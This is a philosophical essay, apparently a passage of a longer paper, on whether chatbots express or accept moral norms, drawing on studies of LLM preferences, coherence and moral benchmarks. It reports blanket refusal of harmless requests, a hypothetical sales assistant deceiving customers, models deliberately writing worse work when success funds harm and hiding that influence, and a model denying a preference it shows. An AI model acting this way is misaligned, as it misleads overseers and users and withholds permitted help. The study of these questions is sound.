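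It is also doubtful that the people who wrote the training text are expressing anything when the chatbot answers Ana. A crowd's roar expresses its anger because its members are roaring. An opinion poll contains information about people's anger but doesn't express it. The chatbot's answer is more like the poll, although it gives a verdict rather than reporting what people think. The answer may also concern a situation that none of the writers considered, in which case they had no attitude towards it for the chatbot to express.

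Children also learn to say "wrong" from other people and may at first only repeat what they hear, but nobody concludes that they can never disapprove of anything themselves. Dogkas argues that models are different because they have no feelings, which again counts against their expressing anything in Ayer's sense but not in Gibbard's.

The paper's practical worry still applies despite these objections. Whatever "ought" means, unusual opinions may become harder to find and express if people rely on chatbots for moral advice and the chatbots treat those opinions as noise.

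### Assertion, quotation or make-believe

If the chatbot expresses no state of its own, we need another description of what it does when it tells Ana that she ought to stop. It isn't quoting in the ordinary sense, because perhaps no one has ever written that answer. Monti has a subtler version of the quotation idea, based on Jürgen Habermas's view that a speaker claims that what she says is true, that it is right by norms she and her listeners can share, and that she means it. Monti argues that a chatbot can't support any of these claims, because it has no experience of the world, no place among its listeners as an equal, and no inner states to be sincere about. On this view, any authority its words have comes from the people who wrote the training text.

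Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that we treat talking to a chatbot as make-believe. This fits how developers make chatbots. As Sofroniew and colleagues explain, developers train the model to produce the responses of a character, the assistant, and the model does this a little like an author writing for a character in a novel. On this view, Ana could learn from the answer as people learn from novels, without anyone having advised her.

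Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, accept that a chatbot's words are sometimes someone else's assertion. If a clinic's chatbot tells a patient that she ought to finish her antibiotics, the clinic has given that advice and can be held responsible for it. They hold that a chatbot makes assertions of its own only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. They think models trained to be accurate may meet the first requirement but don't meet the second.

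An expressivist can't apply the first requirement to "you ought to stop", since she denies that people use that sentence to describe anything. She would have to ask instead whether the output has the function of guiding what people do, and a chatbot's advice plausibly does. The second requirement is closer to Brandom's view, since Ana can hold a friend to the advice he gives and ask for his reasons.

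Chatbots give reasons when people ask for them, and often withdraw a claim when someone objects. Muhammad tested this behavior by having a model use morally loaded words, then introducing a finding that contradicted one of its premises. The model remained coherent and could discuss revising its position, but it didn't clearly take responsibility for withdrawing what it had said. Muhammad concludes that models' explanations are tools for our reasoning, and that the models aren't yet clearly taking part in it. A single test of this kind is weak evidence about later models. Leighton also thinks that models respond to norms without taking them on as commitments.

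*Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* goes further and calls a chatbot's utterances "degenerate speech acts", because they result from statistical regularities and not from taking part in a practice of commitment. But the same behaviour might result from both. Brandom himself says that human speakers depend on reliable dispositions, and Ana can commit herself to her answers even though neurons produce them.

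Sanctions are a bigger difficulty. A friend who gives bad advice may lose Ana's trust, and would normally mind losing it. A chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations can't know tomorrow that it was wrong today. But a sanction need not hurt, as with the borrower whom the library suspended. A hospital could decide that its staff may no longer rely on a chatbot's advice, which would change what the chatbot's words entitle people to do. The chatbot would be a participant, though, only if it kept score too, by treating its own later claims as needing better support. It can already do something like this within one conversation. Whether it can do so over longer periods depends on how much its developers let it remember.

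Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, rejects the comparison with a friend for a moral reason. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for each other, which is a kind of respect that must be returned. Almotahari thinks we don't owe language models this respect, so they aren't cooperative speakers. But someone unsure whether a model can care about getting things right would also be unsure what we owe it. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, either chatbots don't really speak, or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility to include them.

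### The right sentences and the right states

Suppose a company trains one system to answer moral questions well. When asked, it says that people ought not to deceive their customers, but when a manager tells it to sell as many insurance policies as it can, it misleads buyers whenever this helps. A second system says little about honesty, but it excludes deceptive methods when it plans how to sell policies, and it corrects itself if it has misled someone by accident. On Gibbard's view, only the second system has a state like the one that "I ought not to deceive" expresses.

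An externalist could say that the first system believes deception is wrong but doesn't care. She and the expressivist agree that the company has more work to do, but she thinks the system lacks motivation, while the expressivist thinks it lacks the moral judgment itself.

Anthropic seems to want Claude to endorse its values as well as say that it does. In the document that sets out the values it hopes Claude will have, Anthropic says it wants Claude to understand and endorse them, not merely adhere to them, because imposed values are likely to be brittle. An expressivist should approve of this aim, but she would add that a model could produce the sentence "I endorse these values" without endorsing them. Training a model on a document that says it will endorse certain values may only teach it to say that it does. The model's choices could provide better evidence.

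The same document tries not to assume any metaethical theory. It says ethical words have their ordinary meanings, whatever those turn out to be. If there is a true ethics that binds all rational agents, Anthropic wants Claude to be good by that standard. If there isn't, but there is a privileged consensus that would emerge from humanity's moral traditions as they develop in ways people endorse, Claude should follow that consensus. If there is neither, Claude should follow the document's own ideals, improved by reflection.

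A quasi-realist has no obvious place in this ranking. She may say that cruelty is wrong for any rational agent, whatever that agent feels. This sounds like the first option, but she would be expressing her moral outlook. She would have to use her own moral judgment to decide whether Claude had met the first standard. To ask whether that judgment could be improved, she would have to consider the kind of reflection that the other two options describe.

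Realists may reply that this focus on states of mind is a distraction. A thermometer can give the right temperature without caring about the weather. If there are moral facts, an adviser that reliably stated them would be worth having even if it expressed nothing. Expressivists can accept some of this. On Gibbard's account of knowing what to do, Ana could credit a machine with such knowledge by planning to rely on it, and the practical state behind the advice would then be hers. Unlike a thermometer, though, a system may act on its own, for instance by selling insurance. People then need to know what guides its actions as well as whether its advice is sound.

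Sceptics reply that the machine has no mental states to express. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, accepts that a machine without consciousness could be a moral agent, but argues that existing systems can't act intentionally because they lack mental states. Semler argues that this holds whether we attribute mental states to make sense of behaviour or look for internal representations. Since then, agents that work through long tasks have made it more useful to explain a system's behaviour by its goals, and Sofroniew and colleagues have found internal representations that affect a model's conduct. Semler's further claim, that these systems lack moral understanding, is harder to assess. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the "facsimile problem" of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training.

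*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models can't learn causal relations, and therefore can't understand other minds or perform speech acts. The premise is hard to maintain for an agent that finds a bug by changing one line of a program at a time and checking what happens, as a human programmer would.

A better question for a sceptic is who has the plan. The same network can produce the words of the assistant, a villain or a vicar. If "you ought to stop" belongs to a character, then perhaps the plan behind it does too, and no one really has a fictional character's plans. A father playing Darth Vader may plan to destroy a planet within the game, but no planet is in danger. The comparison fails when the model can act, because a model whose assistant character resolves to send an email may really send it.

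## Do a system's choices show that it accepts a norm?

A company uses an AI assistant to handle its email. A sales manager asks it to forward a file listing everyone's salary, and the assistant declines. It may simply have a preference, such as avoiding complaints from staff. It may be following a norm of its role, that assistants in the personnel department don't send out pay records. Or it may accept the norm that nobody ought to pass on private information without a good reason. This norm is unconditional, meaning that it applies to people whatever they want and whatever their job. Brandom's examples of the umbrella, the necktie and the gossip differ in the same way. Any of the three explanations would account for the assistant's refusal, so the refusal alone gives us no reason to choose between them.

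They make different predictions about what the assistant would do if we changed its goals or role, or asked it to judge someone else.

| What we do | Preference for avoiding complaints | Norm of its role | Unconditional norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change its goals, so that complaints no longer matter to it | It forwards the file | It declines | It declines |
| Change its role to one with no rule about pay records | It declines if staff would still complain | It forwards the file | It declines |
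| Ask about a stranger who forwarded a similar file | It doesn't criticise her | It criticises her only if her job had such a rule | It criticises her unless she had a good reason |

The tests are harder to run than this suggests. If we moved the assistant to payroll, it might forward the file because payroll staff need the figures, which the unconditional norm also allows. We would have to find a new role in which the manager's request was just as intrusive as before.

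The assistant might also refuse any request that contains the word "confidential". In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar describes a study of such "blind refusal". He and two colleagues wrote requests for help getting around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules, along with requests that a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. xAI's Grok helped with the harmless requests but also with many of the harmful ones, while Claude and Google's Gemini were better at telling the two apart. We could test the email assistant similarly by telling it that every employee has agreed to publish their salary and seeing whether it still refuses, since a refusal would then not protect anyone's privacy.

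### One refusal, three sets of goals

Even a complete record of what the assistant would do in every situation would leave its goals open. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this while asking whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They divide an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the scores into choices. An observer sees only the choices. At least three combinations of scores and planner fit the assistant's refusal:

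| Agent | Score for declining | Score for forwarding | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with one goal | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest score |
| Anti-rational, with the opposite goal | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score |
| Without a goal | 0 | 0 | Ignores the scores and always declines |

We can construct the same three agents for any behaviour. For the rational agent, we give a score of 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. For the anti-rational agent, we reverse the scores and have it choose the lowest score instead of the highest, so its behaviour stays the same. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer can already predict everything the agent will do.

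Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation won't reliably give us the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Their three odd agents need hardly more code than a bare description of the behaviour, while a believable account of a person, with her goals, biases and lapses, probably needs more. A short added instruction to reverse the goals and the planning would also turn a believable account into its opposite. (The length of a program depends on the programming language, so they make this part of the argument only for "reasonable" languages.) They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which no observation could supply, and they compare this with Hume's principle that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

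Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus had a similar result, because the woman's dispositions didn't determine which of her answers were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. An expressivist can accept all this. On Gibbard's view, for example, calling the assistant's behaviour irrational given its goals is itself making a normative claim.

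The result also applies to the tests with the salary file. The assistant's statements about the stranger are more behaviour, and an anti-rational agent could write them too. The tests can help only if we assume that the assistant mostly acts on what it accepts and says what it thinks. Researchers can also look inside a language model, which the proof doesn't cover. If they found one part that scored the options and another that picked the highest score, it would be strange to insist that the system had no goal. But they would still have to decide whether a number inside the system was a reward or a penalty, which depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

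### Fitting numbers to choices

Most research on what language models value assumes that the models' choices are rational apart from some noise. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, listed 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or having an asteroid devastate the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They typically repeated each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

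They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the outcome "the salary file stays private" has an average utility of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and "the sales report is ready a day early" has an average of 0.2 and a spread of 0.8. The difference between the averages is 0.8, and the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is 1. Φ(0.8) is about 0.79, so the model should choose privacy in 79% of trials.

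Researchers work backwards from the choices to find the averages and spreads that predict them best. Doubling every average and spread in the example would leave the probability at 79%, so the numbers are meaningful only relative to each other. The main test of these numbers is whether they also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities did predict the models' choices, and did so better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle like the one among tea, coffee and cocoa. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities fairly well from the models' internal activity.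 They concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

Some of the values that "Utility Engineering" reports are disturbing. The paper estimates that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it notes that the model may deny this preference when asked directly.

We can't tell from a high utility for keeping the salary file private which of the three explanations is correct, since each could produce it. Utilities also rank outcomes, and a person's ranking of outcomes can differ from the norm she accepts about what to do. A clerk who accepts that she ought not to pass on private files may refuse to send one even if sending it would stop two other clerks from sending theirs. But if asked only which outcome she preferred, she might well choose the one in which fewer files got out.

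### Rewording, reordering and small improvements

If a model's choice depends on how someone phrases the question, the choice is hard to see as evidence of a value. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating their questions into other languages, adding typing errors, changing the wording, and replacing "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". The models' rankings hardly changed.

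The order of the options sometimes mattered more. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues think this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. As evidence, they show that averaging the answers over both orders makes the utilities better at predicting choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which tested 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards, treats a choice that depends on the order of the options as a response to the form of the question rather than a preference.

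We can distinguish indifference from a habit of saying "A" by improving one of the options slightly. A shopper who is indifferent between two identical tins may always take the one on the left, but she will take the one on the right if it costs less. If a model keeps answering "A" after B has clearly improved, it isn't expressing indifference.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used small improvements to test whether models' preferences are coherent. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from worst to best. One example in their instructions for writing ladders is a generator that goes from poor to excellent. After checking for ambiguous steps, they kept 100 ladders and had models compare every step with each of the same 30 other statements 20 times. If a model prefers a decent generator to a holiday,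 it should also prefer an excellent generator to the holiday. So the share of trials in which the model chooses a step should never fall as the ladder goes up. A model that chose the seven steps in 10, 20, 35, 50, 45, 75 and 90% of trials would fail, because it chose the fifth step less often than the fourth.

On average, only 59.5% of these series passed. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a version of the model GLM-4.5 that had been through only the first stage of training. Some models did better when they could reason before answering:

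| Model | Series that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Mazeika and colleagues found more coherence in larger models, but here GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. Ajayi and colleagues argue that anyone can fit utilities to a fixed list of choices, and that the important question is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases.

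Their test is harsh, since a single answer out of twenty can be enough to fail a whole series. Most series rose overall, and the step on the ladder helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, but their choices didn't consistently reflect this ranking when they compared a step with something else. Ajayi and colleagues accept that some neighbouring steps may still have been too similar for a model to distinguish. They also found much more coherence about life and species than about religion or personal freedom, but they had only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom.

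A change of description can also reverse a preference without making either option better. When language models give advice, they show much the same bias as the people who chose between two programmes for fighting a disease. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports an average shift in risky choices of 0.363 between options described as gains and as losses. The shift was the same size when the researchers used conversational versions of their standard questions. Noise alone doesn't explain it, because it was much larger than the variation between repeated answers to the same question.

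### A different task, a different ranking

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, come closest to testing what happens when a system's role changes. They asked five models to make the same choices as standalone questions and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across more than 1.2 million decisions, the writing task affected the choices far more than paraphrasing the question or adjusting the randomness of the answers did. Broad rankings mostly stayed the same, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. For example, the number of lives in one region that a model valued as much as one life in another could more than double when the writing task changed. In a separate test of how models rank countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and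 the small Llama 3.1 8B the least, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more stable.

Some of this variation may come from writing well for each format rather than from unstable values. A ghostwriter who says in a travel video that Peru has a better atmosphere than Switzerland, and says the opposite in a newspaper column, may have no view of her own about either country. But few people think the worth of a life depends on whether they are writing an essay or a video script. If the email assistant's concern for privacy varied as much as these exchange rates, its behavior in the personnel department wouldn't be enough to show that it accepts an unconditional norm.

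*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model may have several rankings, each consistent, and that its choices conflict because different rankings guide them. Silk also used several rankings to represent an undecided person, but those were rankings the person could still settle on. If the model follows one ranking on Monday and another on Tuesday, it has settled on a different ranking each day rather than remaining undecided.

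### What models say they prefer and what they do

People sometimes say they value things that they do nothing to promote. A forced choice between "A" and "B" is closer to saying than to doing, and Mazeika and colleagues call the results stated preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect how well a model works. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they had each model write competition entries, which were essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. A panel of three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing what was at stake.

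| What differed between the two entries | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome or a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A strong request to make an effort or none | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" or "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

A result of 50% would mean the difference had no effect. The models could clearly write better or worse, and wrote worse when success would pay for something harmful. But they didn't work harder for the outcomes they had said they preferred. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices are no evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere.

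This is a serious problem for anyone who treats fitted utilities as goals, but it is weaker evidence about norms. A good translator works as carefully for a client she dislikes as for one she admires, because she accepts a norm about how to do her job. A model that followed such a norm would also do equally good work for both outcomes. The results don't fully fit this explanation either, since a model already doing its best wouldn't have improved so much when asked to try harder.

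Other studies have found different relations between preference and behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how models answer one-off questions about dividing rewards with how they play strategic games. In the questions, the models gave more weight to their partner's rewards and to the environment than they did in the games. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they did a task. But *Value Leakage* (2026) found that when a task led to a donation, how long models persisted with it depended on who would receive the money.

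Models don't mention this influence in their answers. A man might look harder for a lost umbrella when he likes its owner, without ever noticing that he does. His preference affects his behavior, but that doesn't mean he accepts a norm that the umbrellas of people he likes matter more. He might be embarrassed if a colleague pointed out the pattern.

### Tests that score only the verdict

We could test a system's moral judgment directly instead of inferring its values from its choices. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that do this, published between 2020 and 2025. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 75% compared the models' answers with a standard treated as correct, such as the majority opinion of paid volunteers. Only 48% asked the models for a justification, and 41% checked whether the models were consistent. None tested whether the justification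 had actually led to the verdict.

A test of this kind might describe the salary file, ask whether the assistant should forward it, and count "no" as correct. An assistant that refuses to forward anything marked "confidential" would get full marks. The description would also supply the relevant facts, that the file was private and that the staff hadn't agreed. Snoswell and colleagues object that almost every test presents moral problems in this tidy form. In an ordinary working day, the assistant would have to notice for itself that one attachment among two hundred contained something private.

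They would rather ask whether a system is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them, it treats similar cases alike, and even its mistakes make sense. They think a justification is valuable only if the system would treat the same consideration as binding in other similar cases. This is close to Brandom's claim that a person who gives a reason endorses a whole pattern of inferences.

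LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. A benchmark needs correct answers, so its designers implicitly assume moral realism, an assumption LaCroix and Luccioni think is rarely justified. They also object to using trolley problems as test questions. In one version a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, and in another he can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. Most people would act only in the first case. Philosophers invented such cases to bring out conflicts between moral theories, so the cases are poorly suited to a test that needs correct answers. LaCroix and Luccioni suggest that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, and say which values they mean and whose they are.

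LaCroix and Luccioni are right about the trolley problems, but a benchmark doesn't have to assume realism. A quasi-realist such as Blackburn could also mark a system wrong for approving of cruelty, but he couldn't present the answer key as a neutral measurement. So their question about whose values a benchmark contains is still a good one, even for people who deny that moral claims are relative to whoever makes them.

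### Evidence that a system endorses a norm

If the assistant accepts a norm about private information, it should treat some of its own actions as mistakes. Suppose it forwards the salary file by accident because the file was mislabelled, and later detects the error. If it accepts the norm, we would expect it to tell the staff and ask the manager to delete the file, whereas if it only aims to avoid complaints, it may say nothing. Developers train models to apologise when a user is annoyed, so the best test is a mistake that nobody else has noticed.

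Criticism of other people is weaker evidence that a system accepts a norm, because models are trained on a great deal of such criticism and can easily produce more. It is more informative if it depends on the relevant facts. For example, the assistant should criticise a stranger who sold a salary file but excuse an accountant who needed one, and it should apply the same standard to the manager it works for.

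Reasons are better evidence if they guide later choices. Suppose the assistant says that it declined because the staff hadn't agreed. We can then change the case in several ways:

1. All the staff have agreed. The assistant should now be willing to send the file, unless it can name another reason against doing so.
2. The file lists the staff's illnesses instead of their salaries, and nobody has agreed. It should decline.
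3. The managing director asks for the salaries, and the staff still haven't agreed. It should decline, or explain why the director's request is different.

If a system declines a request and keeps declining with a new reason each time we remove the old one, those reasons probably don't guide its choices. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, recommend matched cases of this kind, which differ in one relevant feature. They gave eight models moral dilemmas and asked them to explain their choices. The models usually defended their choices when challenged. Neuman and colleagues say researchers have no settled way to tell whether such explanations describe what went on inside the model, rationalise its answer afterwards, or are role-play.

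Standing firm isn't enough to show that a system accepts a norm, since a stubborn person does that too. Someone who accepts a norm for a reason should resist pressure but give way to a good objection. We could tell the assistant that the manager is very disappointed, which is no reason to change its mind about privacy, and then that the law requires the company to publish these salaries, which is a reason. If both messages have the same effect, the assistant isn't responding to the content of the objection.

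A system that endorses a norm should also try to resolve the inconsistencies it finds. The GPT-5.4 models improved with reasoning, but this is only indirect evidence that they do so, because Ajayi and colleagues asked each question separately and the models couldn't see that their answers conflicted. A better experiment would show a model its conflicting choices, ask it to resolve them, and then test it on new cases. If the model changed one answer to satisfy the researcher and went on choosing as before, it wouldn't have revised a norm.

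The assistant could pass some of these tests and fail others, as people do. Many people who accept that they ought to keep secrets still tell one and then defend themselves badly. No single test seems essential, but if an assistant failed them all, it would be hard to say what accepting a norm meant in its case.

### Is coherent choice enough?

Some philosophers and economists would say that these further tests are too demanding. They would say that a system has values if its choices are stable, fit together and extend to new cases, and that there is nothing more to find out. Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion suggests a view of this kind. This view has the advantage of treating machines and people alike. We usually judge whether a neighbour values her garden by how she spends her weekends, without looking for a separate act of endorsement.

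The view fits valuing better than it fits accepting a norm. An addict who always chooses the drug may choose more consistently than anyone and still think he ought not to take it. His choices predict what he will do tomorrow, but they don't show how he would defend himself, or that he wouldn't. People who accept norms are also often incoherent. Lazar grants this, and adds that institutions and other people help keep our conduct in order. So the ladder experiment doesn't prove that models accept no norms, just as low rates of cyclical preferences didn't prove that they do.

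Another difficulty for the coherence view is that a system can express the preferences of a character it is playing. Mazeika and colleagues also had a model answer as various American politicians, and fitted utilities to each of them. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. Nobody would conclude that the model itself held all of these values. Defenders of the coherence view can reply that the assistant's usual character is different, because it is the one that answers the email. But then they are relying on what the system does with its choices as well as on how well the choices fit together.

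They can also point out that admitting a mistake, criticising the manager and giving way to a good objection are things the assistant does. If we count these among its choices, accepting a norm may be nothing more than showing a rich enough pattern of choices. Brandom could agree with much of this, since he thinks that people endorse inferences by drawing them and objecting to bad ones. But we would still have to say which of the assistant's actions were mistakes and which were corrections, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that we can't learn this from the record of its behaviour.
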